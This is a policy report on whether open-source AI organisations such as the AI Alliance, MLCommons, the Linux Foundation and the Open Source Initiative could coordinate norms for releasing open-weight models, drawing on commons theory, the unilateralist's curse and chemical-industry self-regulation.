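# Open-source AI bodies as forums for coordinating open model releases

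## Open model releases and the bodies that open developers join

Open-source AI bodies are organisations that write definitions, run benchmarks or host shared projects for people who publish AI models openly. The best known are the AI Alliance, MLCommons, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative. Together they bring in companies, universities, nonprofits and public agencies, including many research groups that are not part of the largest AI companies' safety discussions. None of the four was set up to coordinate model releases, but their range of participants makes them a possible place to agree on what to publish with an open model, what to test first, when to hold back a release and whom to tell when something goes wrong.

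### Weights and open source

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that uses them, called the inference code. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and the weights then contain nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the inference code can run the model on their own machines without the developer knowing.

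The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a seven-step scale from closed to open. At the first step, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three steps are access through an app, access through a programming interface, and access that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The fifth is the open-weight release, in which anyone can download the weights. At the sixth, developers also release the training data and code but restrict what users may do, as the BigScience research collaboration did with its model BLOOM. At the seventh, they drop those restrictions.

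Most models called "open source" stop at the fifth step. Meta's Llama is the usual example. Meta released the first version with its weights and inference code on 24 February 2023, according to PBS News' *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*. But Llama models come without training code, and their licence limits their use.

Ordinary software has an older and clearer standard than AI. A program counts as open source only if it comes with source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. The FAQ to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that when the organization turned to AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be, because a trained model mixes code with data, settings and weights. The resulting definition (OSAID), released in October 2024, requires the parameters, the code and information about the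 training data, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Few developers meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the definition requires.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can patch a flaw for every user at once, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot do any of these things. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

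Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can reverse that training. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more robust. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. Developers therefore have to do most of what they can about misuse before they publish the weights.

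Open weights let researchers look for flaws, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data in-house, and let people adapt models to languages that no large company serves. Because open releases have these benefits and not all of them are dangerous, many analysts ask about a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A known defect of this measure is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a large amount.

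### Four kinds of release norm

A release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer does before, at or after publishing a model. Four kinds matter here.

A disclosure norm covers what developers release alongside the weights, such as information about the data, code and documentation. Under the Open Source Initiative's OSAID, for example, a developer has to supply more than the weights to call a system open source AI.

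Under a testing norm, developers would run stated safety tests before publishing a model. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models of August 2025, its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. It fine-tuned the models adversarially, as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This test matters most for an open model because people can remove the safeguards, so results from the original version are a poor guide to what they will be running a month later. OpenAI ran the test voluntarily, and a norm would lead other developers to expect it of one another.

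A withholding norm calls for delaying or not publishing the weights when a model passes a stated danger threshold. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain one. Signatories set thresholds for intolerable risk and promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below them (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The developer of a closed model can limit access, for example by serving it to a few vetted customers under monitoring, but an open-weight developer who reaches the threshold has to keep the weights private.

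Under an incident-reporting norm, developers share reports of harm or near misses after publishing a model. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. An open developer would find that harder to do well because it can't see what happens when people run its models on their own computers.

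Enthusiasm for disclosure is not evidence of support for withholding, which means a developer publishes less rather than more.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight release's score on an index for comparing models over time and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. A month later it was still the best open-weight model, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind.

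The gap has not closed steadily. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

Other measures give somewhat larger figures. In a May analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. The lag is six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to an October finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Despite this lag, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for roughly $1,000 each, Epoch AI reported in October.

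### The noncommercial developers

Besides companies such as Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai, open developers include nonprofits, universities and state-funded groups that train and publish models without building a business on them. Six of these noncommercial developers come up most often.

| Developer | What it is | What it has released |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 (Allen Institute for AI) | Nonprofit research institute in Seattle | The OLMo language models, from February 2024 on, with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints |
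| EleutherAI | Volunteer collective from 2020, later a nonprofit | The Pile, a large training dataset; GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models for research on training |
| Apertus | Project of EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Multilingual models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (September 2025), with data and training code |
| BharatGen | Indian government-funded consortium under IIT Bombay | Param-1, a small Hindi and English model, plus speech and document models for Indian languages |
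| AI Singapore | National AI programme | The SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, several of them adaptations of companies' open-weight models |
| MBZUAI | AI university in Abu Dhabi | Jais, an Arabic and English model made with corporate partners; the LLM360 models, with data, code and checkpoints |

Several of these groups publish far more than the companies do. Mozilla singles out the Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together. The groups' models are also much smaller. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, compared with about 1.1 trillion for Amazon's Ergo. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but none of the six has a model among the open-weight leaders that Raschka names. Because stronger weights are already free to download, a new release from one of these groups probably adds little risk today. A complete release does spread knowledge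 of how to build a model, since others can repeat the training and change it.

### Why industry forums miss them

The main industry forum is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony that the forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the same six firms as members.

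The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria a developer must meet to join. The developer needs the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It needs a safety record, which includes public guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, review processes that can delay or suspend a deployment, and support for outside research. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

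How strict the first criterion is depends on the definition of "frontier". For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. A model can therefore trail the newest models and still qualify. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a level that closed models first reached about three months earlier, so Moonshot would meet the criterion by that measure. A university consortium with a 70-billion-parameter model probably would not. The remaining criteria refer to "member firms" and include a three-year funding commitment, so they are clearly written for companies.

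All six members of the Forum have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. A developer excluded from the Forum sees only what the Forum's staff choose to publish. Open releases come up in the Forum's public work as a source of danger. Meserole warned the subcommittee about models that rivals train on the outputs of American models and then publish without the original safeguards.

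The Seoul commitments reached further. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. None of the six noncommercial developers in the table is among these twenty signatories.

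One signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, does fit the description. It is a state research centre in Abu Dhabi that publishes the Falcon models, and its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said at the signing that it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR maintains, listed the institute among six signatories that had not done so by December 2025. The others were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Five of the six published open-weight models, but openness alone can't explain the missing frameworks, because Meta and Nvidia have also published open weights and both had produced a framework.

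The commitments fit open developers badly in any case. They apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which excludes nearly everything a university releases. They mention weights only as something to protect from theft and include no provision on when a developer may release them.

### The four bodies

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than fifty founding organisations, many of them universities, to promote open research and technology in AI. Working groups produce most of its output. One of them runs the Open Trusted Data Initiative, a catalogue of datasets with documented origins and licences.

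MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that engineers from companies and universities began in 2018. It became a nonprofit consortium in 2020 to improve AI through shared measurement. MLPerf is still its best-known product, and MLCommons has also run the AILuminate safety benchmarks since 2024.

The Linux Foundation, which took its present form in a 2007 merger, gives competing companies a neutral legal home for code they develop together, beginning with the Linux operating system. Its AI projects include PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build models, and the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how completely a developer has released a model. It can gather members quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), its project on common standards for AI agents, reached 305 member organisations within a year of launch.

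The Open Source Initiative dates from 1998 and is the smallest of the four. It maintains the definition of open source software and decides which licences meet it. The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is its attempt to do the same for AI.

Open developers already deal with one another through these bodies over licences, code and measurements. Getting developers to agree on a definition is much easier than getting one of them to hold back a finished model. The question is whether these bodies could also support shared rules for releasing open models, and which of the four kinds of norm they could support.

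## What theory and other industries say a voluntary body can enforce

A voluntary body cannot fine developers for publishing a model or stop them from leaving. Its rules change behaviour only when four conditions hold. The developers whose releases matter have to take part. They have to agree on a rule clear enough that two people would usually agree on whether a release complies. Somebody has to be able to detect a breach. And a developer that breaks the rule has to lose something it values, such as money, standing or access to customers.

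Monitoring may not be enough to enforce a voluntary commitment if there is no penalty for breaking it. METR could see which Seoul signatories had missed the deadline for a safety framework, but the commitments set no penalty, and six signatories missed it.

### Commons and clubs

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water. Any one user gains by taking more, and if everyone takes more the resource collapses. Yet some communities have managed theirs for centuries without a government running them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

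- Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the community's right to make its own rules.
- In large systems, smaller groups operate within larger ones.

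The principle about changing the rules supports working through bodies that open developers already belong to, instead of handing them a pledge that large companies drafted.

Ostrom's fishers had a direct reason to protect the stock because they lived off it, but a firm that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Club theory explains why the firm might still join a voluntary programme. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) applies the theory to environmental standards. Members pay to meet a standard that benefits the public, and in return only they can use the club's good name. The name has to be worth more than the cost of meeting the standard. It also has to be available only through membership, because a firm could take the same environmental measures alone. The name loses value if every firm joins, since it then no longer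 sets anyone apart.

Potoski and Prakash's test case was ISO 14001, an international standard for how a facility manages its environmental impact. Setting up the required system and getting an outside audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. They compared certified and uncertified facilities among about 3,700 covered by the US Clean Air Act, allowing for past compliance and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join. Certified facilities complied with government rules better than they would have outside the programme.

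That is encouraging, but the club improved compliance with laws that regulators already enforced. Its audience was also rather specialised. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed recognised the standard as a sign of commitment, while only one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers. An open developer would likewise need an audience for any label a body awarded, perhaps funders, public buyers or hosting sites. Without one, a university group that gives its models away would gain little from the label.

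### One early release is enough

Withholding is harder to organise than the other release norms, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose several developers can each build and publish a model with some dangerous capability, and let *t*ᵢ be the month in which developer *i* would release it. The capability becomes public at

*T* = min(*t*ᵢ),

the earliest of those dates, because after the first release anyone can download the weights and pass them on.

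Suppose four developers would release at months 4, 6, 8 and 11, and a norm asks them all to wait until month 12. Without the norm, *T* is 4. If all four comply, *T* is 12, a gain of eight months. If one does not comply, the gain depends heavily on which one it is.

| Developer that stays out | Capability becomes public | Delay gained | Releases that a disclosure or testing norm would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
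| None | Month 12 | 8 months | 4 of 4 |
| The month-4 developer | Month 4 | None | 3 of 4 |
| The month-6 developer | Month 6 | 2 months | 3 of 4 |
| The month-8 developer | Month 8 | 4 months | 3 of 4 |
| The month-11 developer | Month 11 | 7 months | 3 of 4 |

The capability becomes public when the earliest outsider releases it. If the month-4 and month-6 developers both refuse, and the body then wins over only the month-6 developer, the capability still becomes public at month 4.

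Disclosure and testing norms are useful even when only some developers follow them. Good documentation helps a model's users whether or not rival developers document theirs. If three out of four developers comply, three quarters of the releases are covered, though this may not be three quarters of the risk if the developer that skips the tests also has the most dangerous model. Incident reporting also helps when only some developers take part.

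So which developers matter depends on the norm. A disclosure norm gains from nearly any open developer who joins, but a withholding norm needs everyone who would otherwise release early, and few noncommercial developers are in that group. If the Swiss consortium behind Apertus held back a model, it would not delay a capability that people could already get from Moonshot's or Z.ai's weights.

The formula treats the release dates as fixed, but a developer might slow down because its rivals are waiting, or hurry to take advantage of their delay. It also treats the group as fixed, but more developers become capable over time, and each new release date can only leave *T* unchanged or make it earlier. A partial delay can still be useful, since two months is enough time to get many software patches onto people's machines.

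### The unilateralist's curse

The developer who releases first is also more likely than the others to have misjudged the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus or cooling the planet with sulphate particles. Even if every member wants only the common good, the group will take such steps too often, because a single member who overestimates the benefits can act alone.

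In their model, *N* agents consider an initiative whose true value is *V*\*. None of them knows *V*\*. Each forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. When *V*\* is negative, a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and the probability that at least one of *N* agents does so is

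*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

If *V*\* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one agent alone makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten. The risk grows because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even though no agent in the model is reckless or biased.

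The assumptions fit model releases only partly. Companies also release models for commercial reasons, which makes early release more likely than the model predicts. Developers' errors are probably not independent either, since they read the same research and run similar tests. Correlated errors weaken the curse, because ten developers who think alike behave more like two or three independent ones, but everyone may then miss the same danger. The curse can also affect reversible decisions, but Bostrom and colleagues note that irreversibility makes it worse, and publishing weights is almost completely irreversible.

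One of three proposed remedies is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail when the agents don't know who the others are, when the information is itself dangerous, or when well-informed people still disagree.

Each agent can also correct its own estimate. Before acting, it should ask what the initiative is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined. In a worked example where true values also vary around zero, two agents should act only if their estimates exceed 0.54, and four agents only if theirs exceed 1. The agents don't need to communicate, but each must know roughly how many others there are and be unusually disciplined about its own judgement.

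The last remedy is to leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An agent can defer to existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming.

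A standing body could make this last remedy easier by giving developers a place to deliberate and vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise several difficulties with the remedy. A vote among capable developers leaves out those who stopped building something because they thought it too dangerous, as well as the many people the decision affects. A participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably shouldn't have a vote. Deferring to national law recreates the problem among countries, since the most permissive one decides. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block something worthwhile.

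Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that mavericks who ignored their peers have often done a great deal of good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

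The objection has some force for open models, because most releases so far have probably done more good than harm. But the curse matters mainly when a release's value is uncertain and may well be negative, so it supports a withholding norm with a high threshold and gives no reason to hold back ordinary models.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry operated a voluntary code for years with almost no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies. The industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices. Firms were expected to reduce waste, but the programme set no target. One of the association's board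 members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves each year, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

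Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to others in their sector. A stricter test, which compared each firm with its own record, found no significant difference, so King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In King and Lenox's firm-level estimates, the annual rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

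King and Lenox blame opportunism. A firm with a poor record could join and look as respectable as the rest, and a firm that did little after joining faced no penalty. They add that members were protecting the industry's shared reputation rather than clean air, whereas fishers protect the fish stock itself. An association can protect a reputation by working on public opinion instead of on pollution.

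The study's models explain little of the variation in emissions, members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and the code covered more than toxic releases. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash 2002) describes interviews at sixteen mid-sized member firms. Nearly all had become more involved with their local communities, and all had begun auditing their carriers' safety. Responsible Care seems to have changed how members dealt with outsiders more than how they ran their own plants.

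King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The institute oversaw fewer companies and had a government regulator behind it. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### When audits and penalties worked

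Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and resell, had a stricter code than the manufacturers did. Their association suspended several members in 1992 for missing a deadline to assess themselves. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to take part in an outside check of their policies, and later nine more for refusing on-site audits. According to Nash, the association's own members pushed for these requirements. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so a distributor faced a different inspection from each of its suppliers, and many were frustrated enough to want a single common audit. A manufacturer could also stop doing business with a distributor that failed an inspection. Nobody had yet measured whether the stricter code reduced pollution, but it did get members to submit to inspection.

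Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no statistically significant effect.

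An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the missing element was probably independent auditing. The state already required its more polluting plants to hire outside auditors, but the audits were nearly useless. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors found only 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who wanted more work had a strong incentive to report a number just under the limit.

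In 2009 the researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system, which allocated auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

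Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Almost 10% of plants had lost their utilities for some time in the year before the experiment. The audits worked because they gave accurate information to a regulator that could act on it. A voluntary AI body could copy the random assignment and the common pool, but not the power to cut off utilities. Competition law may also limit how severely a group of rivals can punish one of its members.

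### What is different about weights

If one factory emits less, the air is cleaner whatever its neighbours do. These studies are therefore reasonable comparisons for disclosure and testing norms, but none of them tests a rule that fails entirely if one party breaks it. The recombinant DNA pause comes closer, but it covered work that required trained people and a laboratory, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model.

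Inspectors can return to a factory that breaks the rules, and penalties can rise until it improves. Expelling a developer after it has published dangerous weights recovers none of the copies. Ostrom's small first penalties make sense when a community can survive a first offence. A norm of withholding dangerous weights needs either a threat strong enough to deter the first release or a review by someone other than the developer before release.

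The distributors' code worked through commercial relationships, which an open model's users often don't have with its developer. Hosting sites, cloud companies and research funders could apply some of that pressure instead by refusing to deal with developers that ignore a norm. They have less control over copies, because anyone can fine-tune a published model and post the result under another name. This also means there is no clear limit to who a norm would have to bind.

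Open weights are easier to police than a chemical plant in one respect. An auditor needs the owner's permission to enter a factory, but anyone with enough computing power can download a model, rerun a safety test and check for documentation. Harm after release is much harder to track. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law required factories to report their emissions, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable law requires people to report what they do with a model on their own computers.

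## Who joins the bodies and who decides in them

All four bodies admit companies, universities and nonprofits in some form, but membership does not always come with a vote. At the Linux Foundation's AI projects, board seats mostly go to the companies that pay the most. At the Open Source Initiative, companies can only be sponsors, and individuals and nonprofit affiliates have done the voting.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

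The Linux Foundation sets up separate funds for large areas of work, each with its own members, dues and governing board. One of them, the Agentic AI Foundation, looks after common standards for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. It started on 9 December 2025 with projects from three companies (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data. Block contributed the agent goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

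Organisations can join the Agentic AI Foundation at one of four tiers. The dues below, from its membership page, apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Governing board | Working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each | May chair |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election | May chair |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | No seat | May chair |
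| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | No vote and no representation | May take part and propose new groups |

The Platinum places are full. *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*, published by It's FOSS, lists the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Gold members' representative, Zhong Wu of Shopify, joined the board in January 2026, so Platinum directors outnumber Gold directors eight to one. In April the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" as a benefit of Platinum membership only. The current page omits that line but divides the seats the same way.

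The Platinum companies also control which technical work the foundation takes on. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. The board also created seven working groups, which send their proposals to the board and the committee. One of these groups covers "governance, risk and regulatory alignment".

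Members of any tier can join these groups. At first only Platinum and Gold members chaired them, but the foundation has since opened the role to more members. Pineda (2026) wrote in *A Stronger Voice* that members had strong views on standards but were unsure how to contribute. A university could propose a working group on model releases and help write its recommendations, but eight companies would largely decide whether the foundation adopted them.

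The foundation has grown quickly, from 49 members at launch to 146 by late February 2026. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put the total at 190 in May, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put it at 247 in August.

Public and academic institutions joined mainly in the later rounds. Twelve Associates joined in the spring, including the University of Washington, the US Army and two American national laboratories, Sandia and Pacific Northwest. Another 21 joined over the summer, among them Stanford, the physics laboratory CERN and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. These 33 made up about 13% of the August membership and had no votes. None of the six noncommercial open developers introduced earlier was among the new members announced in February, May or August.

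Chinese companies have joined too. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Huawei as one of eighteen new Gold members in February, and Alibaba became a Gold member in August. Gold membership gives each company a say in who fills the tier's shared seat, but no seat of its own. The French developer Mistral AI became a Silver member in February, as did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

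These rivals have worked together on software. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat, and both companies' products now support it. In October the foundation accepted four more projects, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba, bringing its total to ten, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026). One of the new projects makes it easier to move software from one company's models to another's.

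This is real cooperation between American and Chinese developers, but the incentives are unusually favourable because a company benefits directly when other people's tools work with its products. Withholding a finished model brings no such direct benefit, and none of the ten projects asks its members to do so.

### Two older Linux Foundation funds

LF AI & Data, which hosts the Model Openness Framework, grew out of a fund for deep learning software that the Linux Foundation started in 2018. The fund's charter (LF Deep Learning Foundation, 2018) let each Premier member appoint a voting director. When a membership organisation joined as an Associate, its own members gained no rights from that membership, so a network of universities, for example, could not have brought in all its universities through a single membership.

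The current election rules (LF AI & Data Foundation, 2024) give General members representation on the board but reserve the posts of chair and treasurer for Premier members. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists Zhipeng Huang of Huawei as chair and Anni Lai of Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, as the General members' representative. It also lists Lai as co-chair of the Generative AI Commons, the group behind the openness framework. Huawei, a Chinese company, therefore has considerably more influence in LF AI & Data than its Gold membership gives it in the Agentic AI Foundation.

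The PyTorch Foundation's charter has the same three classes of member, Premier, General and Associate, and puts the governing board in charge. A separate technical council coordinates the software projects. Carnegie Mellon and Monash universities recently joined as Associate members.

The PyTorch fund's participation agreement, published by the Linux Foundation, requires members to belong to the Linux Foundation and comply with the fund's policies. A board could in principle write a release norm into such policies and expel a member that broke it. But most of the directors who would have to approve the norm represent companies, and some of those companies would have to follow it themselves.

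### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance had no legal form of its own when IBM and Meta announced it in December 2023. Its founding members included CERN, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Hugging Face, according to ExecutiveGov. RTTNews' *IBM and Meta Launch AI Alliance* also lists the Linux Foundation and MLCommons, so two of the four bodies were founding members of a third. The Alliance's first two working groups dealt with safety tools and policy advocacy. People Matters' *India's AI landscape strengthens as seven new members join* reported that seven Indian organisations joined later, including the model developers AI4Bharat and Sarvam AI.

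The AI Alliance (2025) had more than 180 member organisations when it incorporated as two linked nonprofits in June 2025. One is a research and education charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which allows only limited lobbying. The other, a trade association under section 501(c)(6), promotes its members' shared business interests and can lobby much more freely. The charity's application for tax-exempt status is still pending, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page.

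The AI Alliance's charity is free to join, though the Alliance expects members to contribute resources. Its trade association charges dues and has its own membership tiers. Each Platinum member gets a seat on the policy steering committee, and each Gold member gets a vote for that committee. Silver members and small companies get neither. Association members automatically belong to the charity too. The Alliance now has more than 200 member organisations.

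The dues pay for advocacy. On its membership page, the AI Alliance warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and promises to counter it. Companies that pay for this are unlikely to want the same association to tell them when to hold a model back. The charity would be a better place for a release norm, and it is also the one noncommercial developers can afford.

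The leadership of the two nonprofits has changed considerably in eighteen months. Under the founding plan, IBM and Meta would co-chair both boards, and ETH Zurich would have a seat on the charity's board. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still marked the Meta and ETH Zurich seats "to be announced", and by June it no longer listed them. In August IBM's Anthony Annunziata chaired the charity's board and was the only director listed for the trade association. By late November he was no longer on either list, and the association's list had no names.

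The charity's five remaining directors include Rebecca Weiss, the executive director of MLCommons, and Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who chairs a startup. The Swiss universities that developed Apertus, an obvious choice to represent noncommercial developers, have no seat.

Technical decisions are made at a lower level. When the Alliance incorporated, a steering committee drawn from twenty member organisations, including universities and public bodies, gave guidance on projects. A member can keep control of a project and receive some help with it, or bring it fully into the Alliance, which then governs it but leaves its leaders in place. Project Tapestry, the Alliance's effort to build models jointly, has a separate application process.

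The Alliance also publishes a code of conduct, but the benefits and duties of its membership tiers are unrelated to how members release their models. A developer that published dangerous weights would not obviously have broken any condition of membership.

### MLCommons

MLCommons' founding board in 2020 included Vijay Janapa Reddi, a Harvard professor, alongside representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia. Companies pay dues, and universities can join as academic members.

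The board oversees the organisation, but working groups write the benchmarks. The groups seek a result that every participant can accept, even reluctantly, and vote if that fails. A good technical argument from a university researcher can therefore count for as much as one from a large company, and a company that helped settle the details of a test finds it harder to dismiss the results. But consensus also lets a determined participant delay a decision, and a developer that expects a poor score has a reason to argue for an easier test. The polluting plants in Gujarat had a similar advantage when they chose their own auditors.

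MLCommons can penalise a participant without expelling it, by invalidating a hardware result that breaks the benchmark's rules. The operator of a safety benchmark could likewise withdraw a grade from a developer that tested one version of a model and released another. This would damage the developer's reputation, but the weights would remain public.

### The Open Source Initiative

Individuals can join the Open Source Initiative as voting members, and nonprofits, universities and similar organisations can join as voting affiliates. Each group has voted for some of the directors, but the board makes the final appointments. Corporate sponsors provide much of the money but have no vote. In theory, this is the best of the four arrangements for a noncommercial developer, but the 2025 election showed its limits.

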